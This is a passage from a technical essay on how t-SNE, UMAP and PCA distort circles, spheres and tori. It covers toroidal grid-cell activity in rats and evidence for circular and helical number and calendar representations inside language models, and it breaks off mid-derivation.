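Unlike a torus, a sphere can be opened at a single point. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) uses this difference to diagnose autoencoders, neural networks that compress data to a few numbers and try to reconstruct it. On a sphere, the reconstruction errors should be largest near one break point and fall with distance from it. If the errors are unrelated to that distance, the surface may need to be torn along a curve.

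Puncturing a sphere at a single point breaks very little of the surface but stretches it a lot. Suppose a map opens the sphere at the south pole and flattens it into a disc centred on the north pole, preserving area. The south pole becomes the entire rim of the disc. At angle $\delta$ from the south pole, east–west distances are stretched by a factor of $1/\sin(\delta/2)$, which exceeds three on one ninth of the sphere's surface. A neighbour graph will have many links in that region, so t-SNE and UMAP may well produce a longer tear with less stretching.

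*LDLE* (2021), short for low distortion local eigenmaps, assembles a map from small overlapping pieces. If the surface is closed, it deliberately tears the surface and reports which points lie along the tear and which points were their neighbours in the original space. A reader can then tell, for example, that the left edge of a square map continues at its right edge. Standard t-SNE and UMAP plots don't include this information, but drawing the longest links of the neighbour graph on top of the map approximates it. Comparing runs from several random starts is also useful. An evenly sampled sphere has no natural place to tear, so a tear that moves from run to run is unlikely to be a gap in the data.

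### A spectral start loses the short circle

UMAP's default starting layout makes matters worse if one circle of the torus is longer than the other. Take a torus without the unevenness of a doughnut, and let $A$ be the length of the long circle and $B$ that of the short one. Write $u$ and $v$ for the distances travelled around each. The smooth patterns are again waves. A pattern with $k$ waves around the long circle has eigenvalue $(2\pi k/A)^2$, and a single wave around the short circle has eigenvalue $(2\pi/B)^2$. Since $A$ is greater than $B$, the smallest eigenvalue above zero belongs to the single wave around the long circle. It has a cosine and a sine version, and these fill both coordinates of the starting layout:

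$$\big(\cos(2\pi u/A),\ \sin(2\pi u/A)\big).$$

The starting layout does not depend on $v$, the position around the short circle. The torus therefore collapses onto a ring, and each complete loop of the tube lands on a single point. A plain circle would give the same starting layout.

If the two circles have equal lengths, four patterns rank equally first, and the computer returns two arbitrary mixtures of them. For example, the pair $\cos(2\pi u/A)$ and $\cos(2\pi v/A)$ folds the torus into a square four layers deep.

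Damrich and colleagues computed these patterns for the torus in their benchmark, where the circle through the centre of the tube is twice as long as the circle around it. The long circle occupied the first two eigenvectors above the constant one, and the short circle appeared only in the fifth and sixth. Even a starting layout with three or four spectral coordinates would therefore contain no information about the short circle. Diffusion distance, another method in the benchmark, had trouble for the same reason. It compares how random walks spread out from two points on the neighbour graph, and longer walks give less weight to later eigenvectors. With 8 or 64 steps, the fifth and sixth eigenvectors contributed less than a tenth of their original strength and the method performed poorly, but with 2 steps it did as well as straight-line distance.

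PCA also loses the short circle in two dimensions. The benchmark torus has a variance of 2.75 in each of its two wide directions and 0.5 in its height, so PCA shows it from above, as a flat band with the upper half of the surface lying on the lower half. Comparing the two starting layouts doesn't reveal the problem, because both show a ring and lose the short circle. The later forces can widen the ring into a band, but each loop of the tube has to lie across the band as a line, either pressed flat or cut open. A band-shaped map is therefore reasonable evidence of one loop, but it isn't evidence against a second.

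### Tests with room to succeed

A third output dimension removes the topological obstacle, since a torus and a sphere both fit in three-dimensional space. Damrich and colleagues ran UMAP on their synthetic shapes with 3, 5 and 10 output dimensions. They left out t-SNE because openTSNE, the program they used, supports only two output dimensions.

In three dimensions and with 15 neighbours, UMAP broke up the surface of the noiseless torus. Persistent homology detected the main loop well, but the second loop was lost among the many false loops the broken surface created, and the void inside the tube disappeared. Using more neighbours or adding noise helped UMAP with the eyeglasses curve, but neither repaired the torus. Extra output dimensions made little consistent difference to any of the shapes, except for the sphere's void.

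PCA in three dimensions returns a noiseless torus exactly, so if these runs kept the PCA initialization of the main benchmark, UMAP would have started with a correct torus and broken it apart. Damrich and colleagues suspect that the causes are UMAP's known tendency to fragment surfaces and the heavy tail of its similarity curve.

Sparse sampling explains some of the lost loops. The torus has an area of about 79 and the sphere 12.6, so 1,000 points cover the torus about one sixth as densely as the sphere. With that many points, every method in the benchmark, including those that don't produce a map, did poorly at finding both loops of the torus. Every method did better with more points.

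The layout also seems to be at fault. Damrich and colleagues skipped it and computed persistent homology from the weights in UMAP's neighbour graph, using 100 or 999 neighbours. This detected the torus's loops noticeably better than straight-line distances did. It also detected the void better, but only at low noise. The finished UMAP maps did not recover the surface at higher neighbour numbers, so at those settings the graph apparently held more of the torus than the map did. Li and Zhang came to the opposite conclusion for the trefoil and the Swiss roll, where they blamed the graph.

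The sphere came out better. UMAP kept its void in three or more dimensions but again broke up the surface, creating many loops where a sphere has none. The hole detection score doesn't reflect this damage because no single false loop stood out from the rest. No method can preserve the void in two dimensions, so the t-SNE and UMAP maps scored zero at every noise level.

Li and Mossel used t-SNE to map the ordinary sphere into two dimensions, with the same near-default settings that had left their circle open. They describe the final map as worse than the circle's, though it still showed local structure. They judged this single run by eye, with the points coloured by one coordinate, so it doesn't show whether the sphere opened at a point, split along a curve or folded. The result does fit the theory that a flat map must damage a sphere, although it can keep a circle intact.

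### The torus in rat brains

The activity of grid cells provides a real torus to test these ideas on. Grid cells are neurons that help an animal keep track of where it is. Each one fires at many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same group, called a module, share the pattern's spacing and orientation but fire at shifted positions. If a rat moves by exactly one period of the pattern, the whole module returns to the same activity, so its activity only indicates the rat's position within one repeating tile, a rhombus. Leaving the tile on one side means re-entering it on the opposite side, so the opposite sides are in effect glued together, which makes the tile a torus.

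Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded six modules of grid cells in three rats. To plot the activity of one module of 149 cells, they reduced the firing rates to six principal components, then used UMAP to reduce those to three dimensions. They used spectral initialization and set min_dist to 0.8 and n_neighbors to 5,000, far above the default of 15. The plot looked like a torus, and the activity moved smoothly over its surface as the rat moved around its enclosure.

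The hexagonal pattern may have made this torus easier to draw than the benchmark torus. The pattern has three equally long wave directions, each with a sine and a cosine, so the six smoothest patterns are equally smooth and don't all describe the same circle. That would also explain why six principal components were enough. No one has tested whether the better picture is due to the hexagonal pattern, the far larger neighbourhoods or the amount of data.

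Gardner and colleagues based their claim on a separate measurement rather than on the picture. They write that UMAP does not lend itself to straightforward measurement of topology or to comparison between experiments. They thinned the data to 1,200 points, computed neighbour weights by UMAP's recipe and stopped before the layout stage, so they did not have to choose a starting layout. They then turned the weights into distances and looked for holes with persistent cohomology, which is closely related to persistent homology and finds the same holes.

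While the rats foraged in the open enclosure, the activity of all six modules had the single connected piece, two loops and one void of a torus. For comparison, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's activity in time by a random amount, which destroys the coordination between cells, and repeated this 1,000 times. The features in the real data lasted longer than any in the shuffled data. The same features appeared in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, when the rats were not moving through space.

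They then used the two loops to assign each moment of activity a pair of angles, or position on the torus. Most cells fired around a single position on the torus and kept it between environments. A cell's position moved by an average of 31.5 degrees between the enclosure and a wheel-shaped track, compared with 135.8 degrees when the cells were shuffled. In five of the six modules, position on the torus also predicted the cells' firing in the enclosure better than the rat's position in the room did. None of these tests could have been done with a UMAP plot.

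Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), who reanalysed the data in *How high is 'high'?*, likewise say that the UMAP picture suggests a torus and that persistent homology confirms it. They then compared distances along the neural data with distances in the room. The two agreed best when paths in the room could leave the repeating rhombus on one side and re-enter on the other, as on a torus. They measured the neural distances in the recorded activity rather than in the map, where UMAP would have distorted them. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* also uses six principal components, a three-dimensional UMAP plot and persistent homology, but concludes only that the topology is "possibly toroidal".

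Two loops and a void do not prove that a shape is a torus. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, point out that a sphere with two circles attached at a point, like ears, also has two loops and a void. Their stricter test checks how the loops fit together. On a torus, one can move around each loop independently, and the two movements together sweep out the surface. The two loops on the sphere with ears share no patch of surface. An algebraic operation called the cup product detects this difference, because it combines the two loops into a two-dimensional feature on the torus but gives zero on the sphere with ears. The largest number of such features that can have a nonzero product is called the cup-length, which is 2 for a torus.

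The original study covered 27 combinations of module and condition, and Ivshina and colleagues counted 24 with the two loops and the void. Only 17 of the 27 passed the cup-length test. Two of the ten failures had the expected holes, but the void appeared only after the longer-lasting loop had vanished, so the features could not belong to one torus at any single scale. The other eight had noisy results, which Ivshina and colleagues attribute to small numbers of cells, mixed cell types or their own thinning of the data to 500 points. Those eight include all three cases that failed the original test.

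A failure is weak evidence against a torus, because the test also misses real ones. Ivshina and colleagues tried it on a synthetic torus with radii 5 and 2 and noise of 0.3. It succeeded in none of five trials when they thinned the data to 150 points, and in four of five with 250. The simpler count of holes can be enough if other evidence narrows down the possible shapes. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* cites a theorem that the holes determine the shape of a closed surface, provided that it is two-dimensional everywhere, has no edges or singular points, and is orientable (it has two distinct sides). The sphere with ears doesn't meet these conditions, because it has singular points where the ears attach and the ears themselves are only one-dimensional.

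## Noise, lost circles and false circles

A circle fits in a two-dimensional map, but noise spread over many coordinates can hide it in the data. t-SNE and UMAP are surprisingly good at recovering it. They also sometimes produce rings and clusters from data that contain neither.

### When the noise is larger than the circle

Place a circle of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. If two points are $\delta$ apart on the clean circle, their squared distance $D^2$ in the noisy data averages

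$$\mathbb{E}[D^2] = \delta^2 + 2\sigma^2 d.$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $d = 50$, the noise term is 6.25, so noise alone puts neighbours on the circle about 2.5 apart, more than the circle's diameter of 2. Opposite points end up about 3.2 apart.

Neighbour lists survive this better than distances do. The 6.25 is common to all pairs, so it doesn't affect which points are nearest. Only the fluctuations around it do, and Damrich and colleagues derive their size:

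$$\mathrm{Var}[D^2] = 8\sigma^2(\sigma^2 d + \delta^2).$$

The squared distance between two points then has a standard deviation of 1.25 for neighbours on the circle and 1.9 for opposite points. Its average differs by 4 between the two cases, so noise rarely makes an opposite point look like a neighbour. The average for a point 20 degrees away is only 0.12 more than for an immediate neighbour, so the fine order is lost. With 1,000 points, a rough calculation gives nine in ten of a point's 15 nearest neighbours within 60 degrees of it, compared with one in three for random points, and only one or two in a hundred more than 90 degrees away.

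t-SNE ignores the common part of the noise entirely. Add a constant $C$ to every squared distance, and each term in the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$ gains the same factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, illustrate the effect with two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances became more and more alike, but the t-SNE map kept its two clusters. UMAP has a similar but inexact protection, because it subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour.

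### Where the maps recover the circle

Persistent homology on the raw distances has no such protection. In the benchmark of Damrich and colleagues, its loop detection score for the circle in 50 dimensions fell to zero near $\sigma = 0.2$. With $\sigma$ fixed at 0.25, it stopped detecting the loop at about 30 dimensions. In both cases the noise alone puts two points about 2 apart, the diameter of the circle. In 50 dimensions, the method fails because all distances become too similar for the hole to stand out. The middle of the circle stays empty, unlike in two dimensions, where stray points in the middle close the hole early.

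Distances in t-SNE and UMAP maps still revealed the loop at noise levels where the raw distances failed. The default settings worked best: perplexity 30 for t-SNE and 15 neighbours for UMAP.

Three spectral distances computed from the neighbour graph did as well without a map: diffusion distance, distance in Laplacian eigenmaps, and effective resistance, which treats the graph as an electrical network and counts two points as close if many paths connect them. Their scores stayed nearly perfect up to about $\sigma = 0.3$. Shortest paths along the graph gave only a modest improvement over raw distances. By the calculation above, a graph with 15 neighbours per point has perhaps 200 links that jump more than a quarter turn, and a shortest path can use any of them. Spectral distances average over many paths, so a few shortcuts change them little. The layout forces of t-SNE and UMAP also add up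 over all links. This is why a tear raises the loss only slightly, and it also makes the two methods tolerant of scattered false links.

The maps also started from PCA or spectral layouts, which made the ring easier to recover. The data have a variance of about 0.56 in the two directions of the circle's plane and about 0.06, from noise alone, in every other direction, so PCA already shows a ring. The benchmark therefore shows that the forces in t-SNE and UMAP usually preserve a noisy ring, but it does not show that they can assemble one from random positions.

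The maps did not always preserve the circle. At $\sigma = 0.25$, Damrich and colleagues report that t-SNE tore the circle apart for one random seed, although another of their t-SNE maps at the same noise level shows the loop. Three seeds per condition are too few to tell how common such tears are, and the benchmark's score can miss a modest gap. On six sets of single-cell data with known biological cycles, t-SNE and UMAP maps again beat raw distances on average but did worse than the spectral methods, and their scores collapsed on some data sets.

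Noise sometimes improved a map. The map of the clean circle at perplexity 8 had stray bends, which disappeared as Damrich and colleagues added noise. They attribute the bends to each point in the clean data attracting only its immediate neighbours along the curve. A little noise makes the choice of neighbours less regular and less local, so the links reach further along the circle, as they would at a higher perplexity.

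A higher perplexity can also help with noisy data. Lin and Fukuyama (2023), in *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*, sampled 250 points from each of two linked circles, added seven dimensions and put noise on all ten. They ran t-SNE 40 times at each perplexity and scored every map for trustworthiness, once against the noisy data and once against the clean circles. At the second-lowest of six noise levels, the map that scored best against the noisy data had a perplexity of 40 and did not separate the circles, while the map that scored best against the clean circles had a perplexity of 80 and separated them.

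On clean linked rings the effect was reversed, and high perplexities joined the two loops. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that small neighbourhoods overfit the noise, while larger ones average it out. Their better score requires the clean shape, which is unavailable for real data. They substitute the first few principal components, which assumes that those components contain the structure of interest.

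### A false ring around a dense core

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg and colleagues drew two clouds of 75 points each from 50-dimensional Gaussian distributions with the same centre, one 50 times as spread out as the other. At perplexity 30, t-SNE correctly placed the outer points around the inner ones but greatly enlarged the inner group. At perplexity 50, the outer points formed a circle, although neither cloud contains one. Wattenberg and colleagues warn that a reader who saw only this map could easily mistake the outer cloud for a one-dimensional structure.

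The ring forms because points in a high-dimensional cloud are typically farther from each other than from the cloud's centre. In units of the outer cloud's standard deviation, a typical outer point is $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ from the centre and $\sqrt{100} = 10$ from another outer point, while the whole inner cloud lies within a fraction of a unit of the centre. An outer point's 75 nearest neighbours are therefore the 75 inner points. Both perplexities are below 75, so t-SNE assigns practically all of an outer point's probability to the inner points.

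In the map, no attraction then holds the outer points next to one another. The inner group attracts each of them, and they repel each other. These forces balance in about the same way for every outer point, so the points settle at similar distances from the middle. The higher perplexity spreads each point's attraction more evenly over the inner group, which probably explains why the circle is cleaner at 50 than at 30.

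Persistent homology applied to the map should find one clear loop, so it would not distinguish this false ring from a real one. Suppose the ring has radius $\rho$ and its 75 points are evenly spaced. The loop closes when points $0.08\rho$ apart link up, and it lasts until links to the inner group fill it in, at about $\rho$. Comparing the order of the points across random starts is a better test, because almost nothing fixes the order here and it should change from run to run.

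A single central point can have a similar effect. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE separated the clusters until one point was added at the mean of the data. That point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and drew so much of their attraction that the two clusters disappeared from the map. The PCA projection hardly changed. One such point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

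Li and Mossel proved that no t-SNE layout is accurate for a similar nested arrangement. They placed $n$ points at distance 1 from the origin and $n$ at distance 2, with each point on its own axis. If all points share one fixed bell-curve width, the lowest possible t-SNE loss stays above a positive constant however large $n$ is, so better optimization would not remove the distortion.

### Clumps in pure noise

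*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* also includes a test on data with no structure, 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. The map showed what looked like dramatic clusters at perplexity 2 and an even spread of points at perplexity 30.

The typical distance between two of these points is $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$, and each point's nearest neighbour is, by chance, only about a sixth closer. But perplexity 2 requires t-SNE to concentrate each point's probability on about two others, so it narrows the bell curves until points that happen to be slightly closer attract each other strongly. These points bunch up, and the push separates the bunches. At perplexity 30 each point is attracted to many more others, in no consistent pattern, so the attractions largely average out. Wattenberg and colleagues regard the even spread as informative, because points in a high-dimensional Gaussian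 cloud are roughly equally far apart.

McInnes and colleagues give a similar warning about UMAP, comparing its tendency to find manifolds in noise with the human habit of seeing constellations among the stars. The risk is greatest for small, noisy samples and falls as the sample grows. In 2018 they left the detection of such spurious maps to further research.

Bergam and colleagues showed that for any layout t-SNE can settle on, some data set produces it whose squared distances all lie within 1% of each other, or within any smaller margin. Their proof adds the same constant to every squared distance, which cancels out in t-SNE. For example, moving each point of the clean 1,000-point circle 14.1 units along its own extra axis adds 400 to every squared distance. All distances then lie between 20 and 20.1, but t-SNE's cost function is unchanged, so a ring is as good a map as before.

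That ring is partly real, since every point still has the same neighbours in the same order as on the circle. But the circle now accounts for differences of only half a percent in distance, which can't be seen from the map. Even a correct ring in a t-SNE map is therefore no evidence that the circle is a large part of the data. Running PCA before t-SNE breaks the exact equivalence, but Bergam and colleagues still found data sets with very different cluster strengths that produced similar maps after PCA.

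### Points that are all equally far apart

Li and Mossel proved that the best two-dimensional t-SNE map puts every point on the same spot when more than three points are all equally far apart, or when the perplexity is at least $n - 1$.

If all distances in the data are equal, every $p_{ij}$ is the same, whatever the widths of the bell curves. Putting all points on one spot makes every $q_{ij}$ the same too, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. With four or more points, no other layout achieves this, because four distinct points in a plane can't all be the same distance apart. The highest perplexity a distribution over $n - 1$ points can have is $n - 1$, and only the uniform distribution reaches it. Setting the perplexity to $n - 1$ therefore makes all similarities equal, whatever the data.

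Random points on a high-dimensional sphere come close to this case, because nearly all pairs are about $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The theorem of Li and Mossel gives all the points the same fixed bell-curve width. Choose a constant $\beta$ between 0 and 1/2, and let the number of points grow with the dimension $d$ roughly as $e^{d^{2\beta}}$. Let $r$ be a radius that may shrink as $d$ grows, but more slowly than

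$$d^{-1/6 + \beta/3}.$$

Then, with probability approaching 1, every lowest-cost layout has at least a fraction $1 - r$ of its points inside a disc of radius $r$, and all of its points inside a disc whose radius is at most a constant times $\sqrt{r}$.

The argument extends the equidistant case. Nearly equal distances give nearly equal similarities, so placing every point at one spot gives a loss close to zero. The best layout can't have a higher loss, so its similarities must also be nearly equal. In two dimensions, this is possible only if almost all the points are close together. The layout shrinks slowly as the dimension of the data grows. With $\beta = 0.1$ and constants ignored, the expression above is still about 0.2 in 100,000 dimensions. Magnifying the map would not make it accurate, because most points would still be next to some point that is far from them in the data.

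Li and Mossel also mapped 1,000 random points from such spheres, using the same settings as for the circle. In 5 dimensions, the map already mixed points from different regions, though some local structure remained. In 20 dimensions, the map shrank rapidly during early exaggeration and expanded afterward. In 100,000 dimensions, the map was smaller than in 20 dimensions, both at the end of early exaggeration and in its final form.

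These runs do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They used a perplexity of 30, and Li and Mossel point out that t-SNE then narrows its bell curves and exaggerates the small differences between distances. Equal similarities among 1,000 points would give a perplexity of 999, so the similarities cannot be equal at perplexity 30, whatever the dimension. The theorem also describes the best possible layout, which gradient descent may not find. It explains why such data gives t-SNE so little information to use, but it does not predict that a default run will collapse to a point. At perplexity 2, nearly equidistant data formed clumps instead.

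t-SNE can also produce a ring from input that contains no circle, at least in theory. In *t-SNE, Forceful Colorings and Mean Field Limits*, Zhang and Steinerberger (2021) ran t-SNE on a random graph instead of a dataset. Each of the graph's 40,000 points was linked with equal weight to exactly $k$ others. Such a graph has no circle or other large-scale shape, but the maps for $k$ = 40, 400 and 4,000 had a ring structure, which Zhang and Steinerberger call purely an artifact of t-SNE's cost function.

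Their approximation of that cost explains the shape. Let $r$ now be a point's distance from the centre of the map, and let angle brackets stand for an average over all points. For layouts that look the same in every direction, the approximate cost is proportional to

$$2\langle r^4\rangle - \varepsilon\sqrt{2\langle r^4\rangle + 4\langle r^2\rangle^2}.$$

The first term favours shrinking everything to one spot, as in the equidistant case. The second is a small gain from spreading out. A random graph has chance irregularities, so a spread-out layout can put linked points slightly closer together than unlinked ones. For a given $\langle r^4\rangle$, the gain is largest when $\langle r^2\rangle$ is as large as possible, which happens when every point has the same $r$. The best layout is then a ring, with a diameter that shrinks in proportion to $(kn)^{-1/4}$.

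The ring at $k = 4{,}000$ was only about 0.1 units across, whereas ordinary t-SNE maps of thousands of points usually measure tens of units. Plotting software scales both to fill the page, so the difference is visible only in the numbers on the axes. Zhang and Steinerberger could not get equally clear rings from a second kind of random graph, in which the number of links varies from point to point. The number of links also varies in neighbour graphs of real noise, and the Gaussian cloud at perplexity 30 filled its map evenly, so it is uncertain whether noisy data would ever produce this ring.

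## The evidence for circles and helices in language models

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a vector and revises that vector layer by layer. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. The best-known evidence that weekday activations lie on a circle comes from finding the circle with PCA and testing it by changing the activations directly. Neither step involves t-SNE or UMAP, so the knots, tears and false rings that those methods can produce don't weaken this evidence. But it has other weaknesses, and in 2026 a dispute began over whether anything lies on the circle between one day and the next.

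### Finding the circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and four colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for representations that need more than one dimension. They started from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalizes the use of many vectors at once, so each dictionary vector tends to become specific to one kind of input.

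The autoencoder should represent a circle with many dictionary vectors spread around it, each covering a short arc. Two vectors are enough to span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every point, which the penalty discourages. Neighbouring vectors around the circle point in similar directions, so grouping the dictionary by angle should collect the whole circle in one cluster. Engels and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space, and the clusters recovered both circles almost exactly.

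In GPT-2 they sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. Mistral's layer 8 had 65,536 vectors, too many for the same method, so they linked each vector to the two most similar ones, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5 and treated each connected piece as a cluster. Seven directions evenly spaced in a plane have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours, so that threshold would keep a weekday circle in one piece. t-SNE and UMAP also use a neighbour graph, but here they used it only to choose which vectors to study together. A wrong link could add an unrelated vector to a cluster, but it couldn't turn a straight arrangement into a ring.

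They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster's vectors at a time and projected the result with PCA. In both models, the days of the week and the months appeared in calendar order around a circle. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active, so the circles were usually in the second and third components, and the full shape is closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues picked out these pictures by eye after looking through about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral, so some of the patterns could have arisen by chance. The seven weekdays can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, and the twelve months in almost 20 million. Chance could therefore conceivably explain a weekday ring in one plane, but not a ring of months in the right order.

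Two statistical tests reduce the reliance on visual inspection. A cloud of points in a plane is reducible, in the paper's terms, if some rotation splits it into two independent coordinates or if it mixes features that are never active together.

- For independence, the test measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other (their mutual information) at 1,000 rotations and keeps the lowest value. On a circle, one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other at every rotation, so even the lowest value is high.
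- For mixtures, the test searches for the line that has the largest share of the points close to it. A large share suggests that part of the cloud is really one-dimensional.

The GPT-2 clusters for days and months ranked 9th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score that combines both tests. A different way of combining the tests put the months at 105th. The tests support the pictures, but some other clusters scored higher. A ring of seven tight clumps can also score well, so the tests don't show that the circle is continuous.

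### Overwriting the day

A circle in the activations could be a by-product that the rest of the model doesn't use. Engels and colleagues tested this by giving models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for weekdays and 144 for months. Mistral 7B got 31 weekday problems and 125 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

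For the two models that could do the task, they replaced the starting day inside the model while it was working:

1. Reduce the activations at the starting day's token to five dimensions with PCA.
2. Fit a linear map from those five dimensions to the plane, so that day $j$ lands near $(\cos 2\pi j/7,\ \sin 2\pi j/7)$.
3. Run the model on a problem, and set the activation to the average over all problems, except in the circle's plane.
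4. In that plane, write in the position of a different day and let the model finish.

The third step makes this a demanding test because it averages away everything outside the plane, leaving only two numbers at that token from which the later layers can identify the day. In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation with one from a problem about the other day. It usually did better than replacing the top five PCA components. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

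The circle used in this test was fitted to labelled days, so it might have differed from the one that the autoencoder found without labels. In Mistral, the autoencoder's plane worked nearly as well. At layer 8, it left the score for the new answer 2.01 above the score for the old one, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly. The autoencoder's plane also worked two layers earlier, where the directly fitted circle from layer 8 had no effect.

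PCA was less helpful for the answer itself, because the top components at the last token showed no circle of answers. One appeared at layer 25 of Mistral only after Engels and colleagues subtracted everything that a regression on the starting day and the number of days could explain. A circle can therefore be present but not visible in a PCA plot if other information at the same token varies more.

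### Numbers on a helix

Whole numbers have no natural cycle, but their decimal digits do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, collected GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves. It showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the first PCA component also rose in almost a straight line. They combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation $h_a$ of the number $a$:

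$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big]^{\top}.$$

The matrix $C$ holds coefficients fitted by linear regression. With one period, the curve is an ordinary helix. The full version has four periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100, which share a single straight direction, so the curve spans up to nine dimensions and doesn't look like a spring. They included the period of 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because people count in base 10. The period of 2 gives two points instead of a full circle, one for even numbers and one for odd, because its sine term is zero for every whole number.

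To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on an addition problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the formula's value for the right number. They then measured how much the score of the right answer rose. They compared the helix with the real activation and with three other approximations: the circles without the straight line, the first nine PCA components and a ninth-degree polynomial. The table gives the best result over all layers.

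| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

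For addition, the helix restored 86% of the effect of the real activation and the circles alone restored 82%, so the straight line that turns the circles into a helix adds little. PCA did better than the helix in three of the other tasks, so the activations contain information about numbers that the helix formula doesn't capture.

Because a formula with this many terms might fit almost anything, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran controls. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, it still beat PCA. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. They also fitted the period-100 circle and the line without any number ending in 3, and the missing numbers fell roughly in the right places, with 93 between 89 and 95. Erasing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as erasing the whole activation.

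In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models add by rotating circles in their number representations, like the hands of a clock. In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads carries the two numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. They suspect that the model uses a trigonometric identity to turn the two helices into one, but they couldn't isolate this step. Their results for the sum were also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

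The curve may protect against noise. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's activations had an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding positions along that line gave the right sum less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

### Does the model turn the weekday circle to add?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by first computing 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum and then converting 14 to February. If models add numbers by rotating circles, one would expect Llama to rotate the month circle by half a turn instead.

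Feucht and colleagues' first clue was where the model combines the starting month with the number of months. They trained a procedure to find a few directions in the activations that, when swapped between two prompts, swap one quantity, such as the starting month. At the last token, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, this worked more than 95% of the time for both the starting month and the number of months. Immediately after it, swapping the starting month worked far less often, while swapping the answer worked almost every time, so the model must combine the two inputs there. But Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25. The circle of starting months was present throughout, at the month's own token.

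They then copied the result of the calculation from one task to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. The model gave the predicted sum, with or without the extra hundred, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but the model produced different numbers for them. A model that computed months by rotating around a twelve-month circle would not distinguish the two sums.

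The circles that take part in the sum are the ones for numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and could use them to steer the answers for months, weekdays and hours. (Steering means deliberately changing an activation and observing how the output changes.) They had to make these changes ten times as strong as the natural signal, which suggests that the probes capture only part of the mechanism. They also traced the sum to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feed-forward part of layer 18. Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part cut it only to 86%.

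This is consistent with the earlier interventions on the weekday circle, because writing a new day into the circle changes the answer whether the model rotates the circle or reads off "day 3" and adds in base 10. The interventions therefore show that the circle encodes the day, but not that the model uses the circle to calculate. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model and did not work out how the model converts 14 to February, so a month circle could still have a role in the conversion.

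### Why a concept would form a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a theory of what such curves mean. It treats a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates around a year. If the values correspond one to one with directions in the model, and the correspondence is continuous, the directions must form a shape with the same topology as the values, so dates form a loop and years form an open curve.

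A second assumption connects the distances. Suppose that for two nearby values at distance $d$, the cosine between their directions $u$ and $v$ is about $1 - c\,d^2$ for some constant $c$. For vectors of length 1,

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v) \approx 2c\,d^2,$$

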